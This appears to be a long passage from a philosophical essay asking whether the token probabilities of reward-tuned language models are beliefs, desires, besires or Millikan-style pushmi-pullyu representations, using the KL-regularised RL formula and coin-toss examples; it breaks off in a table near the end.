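One reply is that the depressed Maria no longer has the same judgement, because she had a besire before her illness and now has an ordinary belief that she would express in the same words. This is hard to disprove, but it is also hard to see what supports it if she thinks exactly the same things about her father and her duties as before. It would be simpler to say that she had one belief throughout. Holton thinks Smith's case is only an appeal to simplicity, that we shouldn't add besires to the list of mental states because they explain nothing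 that beliefs and desires don't already explain.

Smith's word "tends" suggests another reply: Maria's besire might still tend to move her, but depression blocks the effect. This is a plausible explanation for a bad week. But if she regains her interest in food, work and friends and still never feels any pull towards the hospital, a tendency blocked by depression no longer explains why she isn't moved.

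Motivation can also weaken without disappearing. In *The indifference argument*, Zangwill (2008) argues against the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate, and says its defenders cannot save it by calling indifferent people irrational. He uses a related argument against besires in another essay from the same year. Edwards illustrates that argument with an example. On Tuesday, John sees a billboard about poverty in Haiti and judges that he should give money to Oxfam. He is eager to donate, but his phone is dead. On Wednesday he makes the same judgement but is only slightly motivated. Zangwill would explain the change by a desire, separate from the judgement, that was stronger on Tuesday.

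Edwards answers that a besire does not necessarily motivate, and that it might be a special kind of belief whose motivating force comes and goes. But if John could lose all his motivation and still have this state, it is not clear why we should say the state has the direction of fit of a desire.

A better answer is that one state can vary in two ways. A note can get louder while its pitch stays the same, and it is still one sound. John's judgement might likewise keep its content while its force declines. So if we can change the belief-like part of a state without changing the desire-like part, that is good evidence that the state is a compound, but it does not prove it. The evidence is much stronger if each part can exist entirely without the other, because the loudness and pitch of a single note cannot exist apart.

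### Blackburn on moral criticism

In *Ruling Passions* (1998), Simon Blackburn objects that besires would make it hard to criticise people properly. He treats a moral agent as a device whose input is how the person takes the situation to be and whose output is the attitude the person forms. His example is a group of schoolboys who tease a shy newcomer. We would like to say that they see correctly that the boy is shy but respond to his shyness in the wrong way. If seeing and responding form a single besire, we can only say that the bullies lack the besire that we have.

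Blackburn criticises John McDowell, who compares moral judgement to the perception of colour. Ross and Turner explain the worry that a bully who "just sees" that teasing is appropriate has a reason to ignore his critics, since he can dismiss them as blind to this. They answer that McDowell and Blackburn could try to change the bully's mind in much the same ways, because both think that moral responses come largely from culture and that training can alter them. McDowell also doesn't treat moral perception as fixed. A bully might learn to see cruelty, just as people can learn to hear jazz as more than noise.

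Edwards has a different answer. A teacher could ask the boys why they tease the newcomer, and they might say that he looks down, blushes and hardly speaks. She could accept this and then discuss their attitude to it. Edwards concludes that a besire can have a belief and a desire as distinguishable parts. That would answer Blackburn, but it removes much of the difference between a besire and a compound state.

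A more basic weakness in Blackburn's argument is that even if besires made criticism harder, it would not follow that people don't have them. The same is true of language models. Developers who dislike a reply would like to know whether the model misjudged what people wanted or was aiming at the wrong thing. If the model's state were a besire, that question might have no answer. This would be inconvenient for developers, but it would not be evidence that the state isn't a besire.

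### Disagreement between beliefs and desires

*Desire, disagreement, and corporate mental states* argues that ordinary desires do not represent the world at all. A smoker may believe that he has no reason to smoke and still want a cigarette. If his desire represented smoking as something he had reason to do, he would be contradicting himself, and so would huge numbers of other people. It is simpler to suppose that the desire only motivates. If desires were a source of information, we would also expect people to argue "I want this, therefore it is worth having", but nobody seriously does.

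The argument is weaker against the view that desires resemble perceptions. Someone who knows that the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are equal still sees them as unequal, without being inconsistent. A craving might present a cigarette as worth having in the same way, without committing the smoker to the belief that it is. The argument also concerns desires in general, so even if it succeeded, a few unusual states could still both represent and motivate.

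### Fileva's case for hope

Iskra Fileva thinks that hope has both directions of fit. In *A State of Besire*, she revises Smith's conditions so that a state is belief-like if it tends to disappear in the face of evidence that not p, and desire-like if it tends to persist. A state could meet both conditions by persisting against strong evidence and disappearing when the evidence is conclusive. Suppose Brown believes that he will get a pay rise, and his boss tells him that he won't. His belief will probably disappear at once, but he may go on hoping that she will change her mind until his next pay cheque arrives without the rise.

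Fileva also argues that hope is more than a belief and a desire. In one example, Vera and Alex each receive a lottery ticket. Both would like to win and believe that they may win but probably won't. Alex hopes to win, thinks about what he would buy and looks forward to the draw. Vera does not hope to win, because she considers the odds too poor and doesn't want to be disappointed. Since their belief and desire are the same, Fileva concludes that Alex's hope must be something else.

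Fileva's revised conditions are too easy to meet. Many firm beliefs survive strong evidence against them and change only when that evidence is conclusive. A man who trusts his business partner may still believe she is honest after seeing several suspicious invoices, and stop only when he sees the bank records. This doesn't make his belief a desire. Smith's definition would exclude it by requiring that a desire dispose its owner to bring p about, but Fileva has dropped that requirement.

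A compound state would also explain why Brown's hope ends when it does. Fileva accepts that hope requires at least a belief that the hoped-for outcome is possible. Brown still believes this after the boss's announcement, but not after the pay cheque. He presumably still wants the money. If so, his hope has lost its belief-like part and kept its desire-like part, as we would expect if Smith's separability argument is right.

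Vera and Alex are harder for a Humean to explain, because they show that hope is more than this belief plus this desire. But Vera also wants to avoid disappointment, and Alex habitually imagines what he would do with the money. A Humean can say that hope is a belief and a desire together with a certain pattern of attention. Attention need not have a direction of fit, so adding it would not turn the whole into a besire.

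Alex's case is also a problem for Fileva's claim that hope answers to evidence as a belief does. His chances may be no better than those of her novelist who hopes for the Nobel Prize, yet his hope seems fine. The obvious difference is that Alex judges his chances accurately and the novelist probably doesn't. If so, the novelist's mistake is in his belief about his chances, and his hope is groundless only because it depends on that belief.

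Hope therefore doesn't establish that besires exist, although it does show that some familiar attitudes are more than a belief plus a desire. If a tuned model's probability stayed high against strong evidence and dropped when the evidence was conclusive, that would not be enough to show that one state had both directions of fit, because a forecast that responds too little to evidence would follow the same pattern.

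### Pushmi-pullyu representations

Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations are a better-supported kind of hybrid, partly because they are so simple. Examples include the hen's food call and the honeybee's dance. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances in a way that varies with the nectar's direction and distance. Other bees then fly there. The dance represents both where the nectar is and where they are to go.

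Millikan bases both contents on proper functions. Roughly, the proper function of a type of thing is whatever earlier things of that type did that explains why the type still exists. A thing may rarely perform its proper function. The eyeblink reflex usually happens when nothing is about to enter the eye, but it has survived because it occasionally keeps something out. A representation is directive if one of its proper functions is to guide its users to bring about what it represents. It is descriptive if what it represents has to be true for its users to succeed in the normal way. The bee dance is directive because it has survived by sending bees to nectar, and it is also descriptive because it works only if nectar is there.

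On Millikan's account, a bee dance can have both directions of fit without any bee intending anything or anyone deciding what ought to fit what. The bee doesn't have to combine a belief about nectar with a desire for it. Millikan thinks that purely descriptive representations came later and require more cognitive abilities, because to act on knowledge of where the nectar is, a creature also needs a goal and some way of reasoning from the two to an action.

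There is evidence that the dance causes a bee to mark the nectar's position on a map in its head. Millikan says that if the bee only ever uses this mark to fly to the nectar and collect it, the mark is a pushmi-pullyu representation too. If the bee could also use the mark to work out a route to somewhere else, the mark would be closer to a belief.

Millikan finds similar cases in human language. When the chair says "The meeting is adjourned", the sentence both describes the meeting as over and ends it. Someone who says "No, Johnny, we don't eat peas with our fingers" uses the same sentence to report a custom and to tell Johnny to follow it.

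### Artiga's objection and two replies

Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that Millikan's idea applies to far too much. Teleosemantic theories, including Millikan's, explain what a representation means by the functions of the systems that make and use it. In their standard form, every representation has a producer and a consumer. When a beaver senses danger, for example, it slaps the water with its tail and other beavers hide. The splash represents danger because hiding helped beavers in the past only when danger was nearby.

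So far the splash has only a descriptive content. The theory needs a further principle to make it a command as well. Artiga's version is that if a representation is meant to make its consumer produce some effect, it directs the consumer to produce that effect. But the standard theory defines a consumer as something whose function is to produce an effect, so every representation would be directive as well as descriptive. A person's belief that Paris is in France would be a pushmi-pullyu representation, and the term would no longer distinguish the bee's dance from human thought. Artiga does not say whether teleosemanticists should give up pushmi-pullyu representations or change the rest of the theory.

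Millikan has replied that Artiga misunderstood her position and left out features of it that block his conclusion. Her original paper suggests one way to block it. A directive representation must guide its users to produce what it represents, not just affect them in some way. A belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet can help someone to stay dry, or to infer that Susan has returned the umbrella she borrowed. It contributes to many actions without directing any one of them. Artiga could still say that the belief directs the reasoning system to take the umbrella into account. That seems a rather weak kind of command, but a defender of Millikan needs to explain why it doesn't count.

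Another philosopher, Bauer, thinks the idea of pushmi-pullyu representations can survive even if Artiga is right. In his view, they help explain how simple organisms adjust their behaviour to their surroundings without reasoning, whichever theory of meaning is true. If they conflict with Millikan's theory, then that theory is inadequate. But Bauer thinks they explain little or nothing about human thought and language, or about signalling among complex animals. He also suspects that a signal involving no inference is at best a borderline case of representation. If he is right, comparing a token probability to a bee's dance may explain the model's behaviour without attributing much of a mental state to it.

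### Three hybrids and a tuned model

If a besire is any single state with both directions of fit, the bee's dance could count as one. But philosophers proposed besires for creatures that reason, and the dance leads to action in a different way. Someone with a besire that racism is wrong can draw conclusions from it, and still has to work out whether to vote, protest or speak to a colleague. The dance leads to the flight without a separate inference to connect the fact with the action.

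| Hybrid | How it is built | How it leads to action | What a tuned model would have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound state | A belief and a desire that could exist apart | The two combine, as in "raters like this, and I want a high rating" | A forecast that can change while the preference stays the same, and a preference that can change while the forecast stays the same |
| Besire | One state with both directions, in a system that can reason | It motivates without a separate desire, and reasoning can settle what to do | A state that responds to evidence, steers the reply towards a result and enters into further reasoning, with no way to remove one role and keep the other |
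| Pushmi-pullyu representation | One signal with a descriptive and a directive content, simpler than a belief or a desire | It produces a response directly | A state that varies with the situation and leads directly to a suitable output, that training preserved for this reason, and that the model uses for nothing else |

Suppose a tuned model answers "heads" because raters have liked that answer, and researchers then tell it that raters now prefer "tails". If it switches, its forecast may have changed while its desire for approval stayed the same. But a besire that "heads" is the right thing to say would also give way to such evidence. The reverse case, which resembles Maria's depression, is more informative. If researchers could remove the model's tendency to say "heads" while it still correctly predicted that raters like "heads", the compound state would be the better explanation. If the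 prediction always disappeared along with the tendency, a besire would become more plausible, although the researchers' method might be too crude to separate two closely connected states.

To test whether a state is a pushmi-pullyu representation, researchers would look at what else the model does with it. If the model also uses the state to predict how another speaker would call the toss, or to explain why raters like "heads", the state has more uses than the mark on the bee's map. Training must also have preserved the response because it suited the situations in which the model gave it. If "heads" became common as an accidental side effect of rewarding something else, it would be closer to the tennis player's double fault, a disposition to act that neither describes nor directs anything.

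The same model could fit different descriptions on different tasks. A one-word answer to a prompt about a coin leaves little room for inference and might work much like the bee's dance. A model that writes out several possible replies, predicts how a user will react to each and then chooses one at least goes through the steps that a compound state requires.

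## Mathematical evidence: what is inside a reward-tilted token probability

A chatbot's one-word answer to a prompt about a coin gives little evidence of whether a belief and a desire produced it. But for one common kind of reinforcement learning, we can calculate the exact probabilities that the training aims at. Each is the product of a factor from the base model and a factor from the reward, so one might call the first factor a belief and the second a desire.

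### Deriving the formula

Let P₀(y) be the probability that the base model gives to a complete reply y, and let r(y) be the reward for that reply. Training looks for new probabilities P(y) that make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward under P − β × KL(P ‖ P₀)

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far P has moved from P₀. It is the average of log(P(y) / P₀(y)) over replies drawn from P, and it is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and positive otherwise. Beta, written β, is the price of each unit of divergence. The best possible P is

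P*(y) = P₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerator over all possible replies, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, calls this the "reward-tilted reference". If beta is 0.1 and one reply earns 0.1 more than another, the tilt multiplies its odds against the other reply by about 2.7.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Take any candidate P and measure its divergence from P*. Since log P*(y) equals log P₀(y) + r(y)/β − log Z, the divergence works out as

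KL(P ‖ P*) = KL(P ‖ P₀) − (average reward under P)/β + log Z

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

average reward under P − β × KL(P ‖ P₀) = β log Z − β × KL(P ‖ P*)

Training adjusts P to increase the left side. On the right, Z does not depend on P, so the total increases only if the divergence between P and P* decreases. That divergence has a minimum of zero, which it reaches only when P equals P*.

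*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same result by calculus, and the last step but one is the logarithmic form:

log P*(y) = log P₀(y) + r(y)/β + constant

On this scale the base model and the reward each contribute a term, and the two terms simply add.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to statistical physics and control theory, and says that researchers who tune language models largely rediscovered it. In physics, the formula gives the Boltzmann distribution, in which a gas molecule is more likely to be in a low-energy state than a high-energy one. Nobody concludes that the molecule wants low energy, so an exponential factor of this kind can't be enough to make something a desire.

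### From whole replies to single tokens

The formula so far is about complete replies, but a language model chooses one token at a time. To find the tuned probability of a token a after the text s, we add up P* over every reply that continues s with a. The result is

P*(a | s) = P₀(a | s) × E₀[exp(r/β) | s, a] / E₀[exp(r/β) | s]

Here E₀ is the average over all the ways the base model might continue. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, proves an equivalent formula for cases where nothing random happens outside the text. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) takes the logarithm of the same average, multiplies it by beta and treats the result as the value of an unfinished reply.

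The reward factor for a token therefore depends on how much raters like that token, what the base model would probably write next, and how well those continuations would score. Suppose a model can begin an exam answer with "Proof" or "Roughly", and the base model gives each equal probability. After "Proof", the base model earns full marks one time in ten and no marks otherwise, while after "Roughly" it always earns half marks. With beta at 0.1, the two averages are about 2,204 and 148, so the tuned model begins with "Proof" 94 percent of the time.

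The tuned model gives "Proof" a high probability, even though "Proof" earns only 0.1 on average and "Roughly" earns 0.5, because tuning also changes the probabilities of later tokens. After "Proof", the tuned model is more likely to produce the continuations that earn full marks. A larger beta penalises this change more heavily, and with beta at 1 the probability of "Proof" falls to 0.42. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which the value of a position ranges from the average reward when beta is very large to the maximum reward when beta is close to zero.

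So the factor that was supposed to be the desire contains a forecast. It resembles a person's wish to go to the corner shop because they want milk and expect the shop to have some. Hume's followers would divide that wish into a desire for milk and a belief about the shop. In the formula, the reward r would be the desire, and the base model's probabilities for the continuations would be the belief. Even r may have come from a forecast, since a reward model predicts people's choices. During tuning, though, r is the standard for the replies, and nobody corrects it when a reply scores badly.

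### Two rewards that both give 0.917

Suppose a base model gives "heads" a probability of 0.6 and "tails" 0.4 as its call of a coin that has already landed. Suppose also that 0.6 is its credence that the coin landed heads, which is a strong assumption for a model trained to predict text, and that coins like this one land heads 60 percent of the time. Beta is 0.1.

In one version of the training, a correct call earns 1 and a wrong call earns nothing. Calling "heads" then earns 0.6 on average and calling "tails" earns 0.4. The tuned odds of "heads" against "tails" are

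(0.6 / 0.4) × exp((0.6 − 0.4) / 0.1) = 1.5 × 7.39 = 11.08

which is a probability of 0.917. We can check that this is the best compromise. The base model's own probabilities give an average reward of 0.52 and cost nothing in divergence, so they score 0.520. Always calling "heads" raises the reward to 0.6 but costs 0.051, for a score of 0.549. A probability of 0.917 scores 0.558.

In the other version, raters like the word "heads" and reward it 0.2 more than "tails", however the coin landed. The reward difference is again 0.2, so the odds are again 11.08 and the probability is again 0.917. Only the first reward depends on how the coin landed, but someone who sees only the 0.917 can't tell which reward produced it. They would have to see what happens when the payoffs or the evidence about the coin changes.

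In the first version, 0.917 is also hard to classify by asking what would make it wrong. It is much too high as a credence about the coin, which lands heads only 60 percent of the time. But it is too low to maximize correct calls, because always calling "heads" would be right 60 percent of the time, while the tuned model is right 58.3 percent of the time, up from the base model's 52 percent. The number is exactly right only as a compromise between earning reward and staying close to the base model.

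### Who controls the coin

The calculation for correct calls used the average reward for each call, rather than averaging exp(r/β) over heads and tails the way the token formula averages it over continuations. Zhang gives a simple case that shows why. A model has only one possible action, after which a fair random draw sets the reward to either 0 or 1. No training can raise the model's success rate above one half, but the formula gives a higher rate if we apply the exponential to each outcome of the draw, as though training could influence the draw.

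When the model does write the outcome, however, the token formula is correct. For example, the model might write a story in which a character calls a coin toss and the narrator then reports how the coin landed. The base model gives the character's "heads" a probability of 0.6, and makes the coin land heads 60 percent of the time whatever the call. A story in which the call is correct earns a reward of 1. With beta at 0.1, tuning raises the probability that the character calls "heads" only to 0.692, but it makes the coin agree with the call more than 99.99 percent of the time.

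Both models earn reward when a call matches a coin. The model that calls a real coin can only improve the match by changing its calls, as the detective would change his list. The storyteller mostly improves it by changing the coin, as the shopper would change what is in his bag. Whether the call or the coin gets adjusted depends on which one the model controls, and the exponential factor doesn't determine that.

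### Two factors as two states

The formula provides an obvious argument for a compound state, because one factor would exist without any reward and the other depends on what earns reward. The argument would succeed if we could replace either factor and keep the other, as we can with the Roomba's map and cleaning routine.

Some systems keep the base model and the reward estimate separate. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) leaves the base model frozen and combines it, when choosing each token, with a value function that estimates the reward an unfinished reply will eventually earn. An engineer could train a new value function for different raters without changing the base model. The separation is not complete, because the value function's estimates depend on how the base model would finish the reply, so a new base model would make them out of date.

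For an ordinary tuned model, one can recover the reward factor by comparing the model with its starting point. Rearranging the logarithmic form gives

β × log(P*(y) / P₀(y)) = r(y) − constant

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, applied this idea token by token to a model that summarised Reddit posts. They had tuned it with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. In one post, a job applicant asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 and was offered 38,000. The researchers changed the summary to say the offer was 250,000 for a management position. When they compared the tuned model with the starting model, the incorrect salary and job title stood out from the other tokens, although the training had only compared whole summaries.

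Rafailov and colleagues also discuss methods that apply such a comparison to another model. One method multiplies a different base model's token probabilities by the ratio of a tuned model's probabilities to an untuned model's. This looks like giving one person's preferences to someone with different beliefs, and it is the best mathematical support for the compound reading.

This is still evidence for a claim about several models used together, because the tuned model does not use its starting model when it generates text and would work just as well if that model were deleted. The comparison also depends on training having reached the optimum. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) sets out the conditions under which differences in log-probability measure the expected benefit of a token, and warns that an arbitrary scoring model need not satisfy them. One can always calculate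 the ratio between two models' probabilities, but it may not correspond to anything either model was trained to achieve.

### The same product as a Bayesian belief

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, instead treat the base model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the tuned model as the posterior, or updated belief. Bayesian inference multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how likely the new evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. On this view, training with a penalty approximately calculates a posterior, and nothing in the formula has to be a desire.

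Korbak and colleagues mainly argue that this kind of training works because it matches the model to a target distribution, and that "reinforcement learning" is merely one description of it. If developers maximise reward without the penalty, the model tends to collapse into a few high-scoring replies. But some methods bring a model close to a target distribution without maximising reward at all, and these work about as well as the usual method. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates and proves the equivalence for agents that act over many steps.

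This is a good argument about why tuned models stay fluent and varied, but it doesn't show that their probabilities are beliefs, because the equivalence holds in both directions. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a patient has flu, and the patient then tests positive on a test that is 7.39 times as likely to be positive if he has flu as if he doesn't. The doctor's odds go from 1.5 to 11.08, and her probability becomes 0.917. Her new probability is an ordinary belief, but we could also describe her as maximising a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability of the test result given each diagnosis, with a penalty for moving away from her earlier opinion. If the formula were enough to make every tilted probability a belief, it would also make the doctor's belief a pursuit of reward.

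The doctor's second factor comes from an observed test result. For the tuned model, Korbak and colleagues say the evidence is the assumption that the model is optimal for the reward, and nobody has observed that.

*Soft Policy Optimization* shows how to turn this assumption into an event with a probability. It subtracts a constant from the rewards so that none is above zero, which doesn't affect the optimum, and then treats exp(r/β) as the probability that a reply "succeeds". In the coin example, subtracting 1 makes the average rewards −0.4 and −0.6. We can then imagine a filter that keeps 1.8 percent of the base model's "heads" calls and 0.25 percent of its "tails" calls. Of the calls that remain, 91.7 percent are "heads".

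The 0.917 is therefore an accurate forecast of the calls that would get through this imaginary filter. That answers one objection to the belief reading, that no frequency seems to check a tuned model's probability. But the developers' reward determines the filter, and the tuned model goes on to make its calls in those proportions. Suppose a shopper correctly works out what would be in his bag if his wife were pleased with the shopping, and then buys those things. His answer is a forecast made on the supposition that he succeeds. If he comes home with margarine instead of butter, the mistake is still in what he bought. Korbak and colleagues show how the tuned probability could be calculated as a belief, but they don't show that it should be corrected as one.

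### Many factorisations of one number

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, point out that the optimum depends only on the sum of the reward and the base model's log-probability. (They set beta to 1, so the reward needs no scaling.) Different combinations of reward and log-probability with the same sum therefore lead to the same tuned model. Each row of this table gives a base probability and a difference in reward that produce a tuned probability of 0.917 when beta is 0.1.

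| Base probability of "heads" | Extra reward for "heads" over "tails" | What the pair would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.325 | A forecast of "tails", outweighed by a strong reward for "heads" |
| 0.5 | 0.241 | No expectation either way, and a clear reward for "heads" |
| 0.6 | 0.200 | The example above |
| 0.9 | 0.021 | A confident forecast and almost no reward |
| 0.917 | 0 | A forecast that tuning left unchanged |
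| 0.99 | −0.219 | Near certainty of "heads", reduced because raters preferred "tails" |

A person who knows the starting model can tell which row is right, but the number 0.917 alone is not enough to identify it. Rafailov and colleagues prove a more general result, that the scores any language model uses to compute its token probabilities are optimal for some reward. This includes base models that never received a reward. The reward might be very strange, but it always exists, so being able to describe a model's probabilities as the pursuit of a reward is no evidence that the model has a desire.

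These results seem to favour a single state. The network's parameters do not store P₀ and r separately, and a single set of scores determines each token. According to Blondel and colleagues, those scores can combine the immediate reward for a token with the value of what may follow it, so a model can choose a token without first writing out possible continuations. A prompt could then lead to "Proof" rather than "Roughly" as directly as a hen's call makes a chick run.

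A single number at the output is weak evidence of a single state behind it, because any system that acts has to combine whatever it contains into one action. Someone with an ordinary belief about a coin and an ordinary desire to be right also has just one probability of saying "heads".

We can describe the temperature of shower water as a mixture of hot and cold whether the shower has two taps or draws from a tank of premixed water, so the description doesn't tell us which kind of shower it is. You can turn down the hot water and leave the cold alone only if there are two taps. Similarly, separability, in the sense that would show a compound state, requires components that can be adjusted independently.

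The logarithmic form is compatible with two kinds of neural network. Training might leave the base model's forecasts mostly intact and add a separate contribution from the reward, as in the formula. Or it might change the same parameters that produced the forecasts, so that no part of the network still computes the original probability. Both networks could give "heads" a probability of exactly 0.917. To tell them apart, researchers have to look inside the network or try to change the forecast and the reward contribution separately.

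### When training misses the optimum

Everything so far assumes that training finds P*. Zhang says that the theorem connecting a tuned model's probabilities with optimal values describes an exact fit, not the outcome of training a neural network. The proof compares all possible sets of probabilities, but a network of a given size can produce only some of them, and developers stop training after a limited number of steps. The penalty also may not be what keeps the model close to its starting point. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early, once the model has moved a certain distance.

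Many developers have also removed the penalty. Dymetman cites two papers from 2025 that recommend omitting it when models learn to write long chains of reasoning. Lambert gives several examples from 2026. The recipe for GLM-5 leaves out the penalty to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model. When Lambert and his colleagues tested TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so they set beta to zero. Lambert says developers can do without the penalty partly because programs that check answers are much harder to exploit than reward models.

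Lambert notes that the tilted formula does not apply to all of these runs. Some developers still limit how far the model moves, but they measure the distance from the recent version that generated the training data rather than from the original model. Zhang's method does this too. In the variant that scores whole replies, each round trains the model toward the recent version's probabilities multiplied by exp(r/β).

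If such rounds are repeated, each one reaches its target and the reward stays the same, the probabilities after n rounds are proportional to P₀(y) × exp(n × r(y)/β), the same as after one round with beta divided by n. Suppose the reward for calling "heads" is 0.2 higher than for calling "tails", and beta is 1. One round raises the probability of "heads" from 0.6 to 0.647, and ten rounds raise it to 0.917. The base model's factor remains in the formula, but the reward's factor grows with every round and nothing pulls the model back towards its original forecasts.

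### What remains as beta goes to zero

Beta determines how much the base model's probability influences the tuned one. In the coin example, the tuned probability of "heads" is 0.647 when beta is 1, 0.917 when it is 0.1 and 0.988 when it is 0.05. It approaches 1 as beta approaches zero. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), a paper on image generators, proves the general result that if one output has a higher reward than every other, it gets all the probability in this limit, whatever nonzero probability the base model gave it.

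If raters simply like the word "heads", no forecast about the coin remains in the final token probability, and the reward contained none either. If the reward is for correct calls, the model calls "heads" because heads is the more likely result, so its choice still depends on how the coin tends to land. But the probability no longer reflects how likely heads is. A coin that lands heads 51 percent of the time and one that lands heads 99 percent of the time both lead to a probability of 1 for "heads", which looks more like a decision than a credence.

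The forecast of later text becomes cruder in a similar way. In the exam example with beta near zero, "Proof" beats "Roughly" even if only one continuation in a million earns full marks. Only the possibility of full marks matters, because the divergence needed to reach them carries almost no penalty.

The result is different when many outputs tie for the highest reward, as they do when a program marks each answer right or wrong. Dymetman gives an example with five possible answers. The base model gives the three correct ones probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and the two wrong ones 0.25 each. As beta approaches zero, the probabilities of the wrong answers approach zero and those of the correct ones approach 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. The probability of each correct answer doubles, so the reward removes the wrong answers without changing the relative probabilities that the base model gave the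 correct ones.

In this limit the token formula also becomes much simpler:

P*(a | s) = P₀(a | s) × P₀(correct | s, a) / P₀(correct | s)

This is Bayes' theorem, and the right side is the base model's probability that a comes next, given that the answer will turn out to be correct. The reading of Korbak and colleagues is strongest here, because the evidence is the fact that an answer is correct rather than an invented event with a probability of exp(r/β). One could check the number by generating many answers with the base model, throwing away the wrong ones and counting how often a comes next in the rest. These probabilities also form an ideal policy for getting answers right, so the forecast and the plan of action are identical, and the mathematics gives no reason to call them one rather than the other.

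Dymetman doubts that real training reaches this limit. He compares two imperfect models for the five-answer example. One is right 93 percent of the time and keeps the correct answers in nearly the ideal proportions. The other is right 98 percent of the time but gives 88 percent of its probability to a single answer. When beta is small enough, the second scores higher on the training objective, because a small gain in accuracy outweighs a large loss of variety. A network that can't match the ideal will tend to concentrate on a few correct answers, and more so as beta gets smaller.

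Setting beta to exactly zero, as the TMax recipe does, differs from letting it approach zero because the objective no longer depends on the base model. Every model that is always right then gets the same score, whether it gives one correct answer every time or all the correct answers in the base model's proportions. Which of these models training produces depends on where it starts and how it proceeds. Lambert cites research finding that, among the solutions to a new task, reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tends to reach ones close to the original model. Dymetman cites several studies in which such training made answers less varied. These findings are compatible, since a model can lose variety and still be closer to its starting point than other solutions would be. But with no penalty, whatever remains of the base model's forecasts is left over from its earlier training, and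 the objective does nothing to restore what is lost.

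## Evidence from training: what a token probability is selected to match

We can't tell from the formula for the tuned probabilities whether they are beliefs or desires, and many developers no longer use the penalty it depends on. How training arrived at a probability may be better evidence. In Anscombe's example, a shopper whose purchases don't match his list corrects the purchases, while a detective recording what he buys corrects the record. For a token probability, we can similarly ask what training changed when there was a mismatch.

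This argument uses Millikan's sense of function, the past effects of a thing that explain why it still exists. Biologists have to reconstruct the history of the bee dance, but developers choose a model's training procedure and can look up what the procedure did.

### Which mismatch training corrects

Suppose that 60 percent of the documents containing a certain prompt continue with "heads" and 40 percent with "tails", and let p be the probability that a base model gives "heads". The model computes p from an internal score. Each time a document continues with "heads", a step of training raises the score in proportion to 1 − p. Each time one continues with "tails", it lowers the score in proportion to p. The average change is proportional to

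0.6 × (1 − p) − 0.4 × p = 0.6 − p

Training tends to lower p if it starts at 0.7 and raise it if it starts at 0.5, and in both cases p settles at 0.6. The documents stay fixed, and whenever p doesn't match them, training corrects p, as the detective corrects his list.

In reinforcement learning the model writes the word itself, and it writes "heads" with probability p. The basic update is the same as before, except that training multiplies it by the reward. If "heads" earns r₁ and "tails" earns r₂, the average change is proportional to

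p × (1 − p) × r₁ − (1 − p) × p × r₂ = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂)

This formula contains no real-world frequency. If "heads" earns more, p keeps rising toward 1, though more slowly at 0.9 than at 0.6, and more slowly still at 0.99. A penalty for moving away from the base model would stop the rise below 1, at the value given by the tilting formula. *Express Your Doubts* makes the related point that rewards apply to single outputs, not to a distribution over outputs. An ordinary reward can mark one call of "heads" as bad, but it doesn't correct a model for calling heads 99 times in 100 when 60 would be more accurate.

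So the base model's p has the direction of fit of a belief, and the belief is about text. The tuned model's p is high because writing "heads" led to good scores, so its function is to get "heads" written. On Millikan's account, that would make p a directive, provided that p represents "heads" and doesn't merely cause it to be written.

### Expectations that make themselves true

A base model's probabilities match the words it generates, just as a tuned model's do. But pretraining doesn't involve generating text, so this match didn't shape the base model's probabilities, and by the argument from function it is only a side effect.

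In reinforcement learning, the words a model generates affect training, but not because they fit its probabilities. A model that gives "heads" a probability of 0.1 matches its own output as well as one that gives it 0.9.

People's expectations about their own actions can work like this too. A man who expects to stand up and then does is right, but he would also have been right if he had expected to stay in his chair and stayed there. Accuracy alone can't determine which he should expect, so something else has to, such as whether he wants to stand.

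This is a problem for the view that a tuned probability is the model's forecast of its own reply. The forecast is accurate, but any other value would have been equally accurate, so accuracy can't explain why the probability is 0.99. Reward selected that value from all the self-confirming ones. Selecting among equally accurate forecasts is a large part of what desires do, but habits do it too, and the man may stand up at six every evening because he always has.

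We could call a system "purely epistemic" if every update it receives depends on whether something was true or false, rather than good or bad. Pretraining meets this condition. A stricter definition also requires that only accuracy be optimised, and that learning ignore any effect the predictions have on the world. Learning then works in only one direction, by changing the predictions to fit the world.

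A system can meet the looser definition but fail the stricter one. For example, a program might publish forecasts of bank failures and learn from whether they come true. If depositors read the forecasts and withdraw their money, a forecast of failure can cause the failure. Every update still depends on whether the forecast came true, but training then strengthens forecasts that make themselves true, so part of their function is to bring about what they describe.

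A base model cannot make its predictions true by changing the documents it learns from, because those documents are fixed. A flexible enough network might compute its predictions by a process that has its own aims, and training would not remove that process if the predictions were accurate. But training on fixed text gives no advantage to predictions that change the world, so the argument from function still puts a base model's probabilities on the side of belief.

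### Three targets for one number

Even if a token probability should match something, it could have several targets. *Express Your Doubts* distinguishes the distribution of text, the best response to a question, and the probability of events in the world. The table gives the correct probability of "heads" for each target when a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and writers report heads 70 percent of the time.

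| Target | Correct probability of "heads" | What would show that a number is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.7 | A count of how documents continue |
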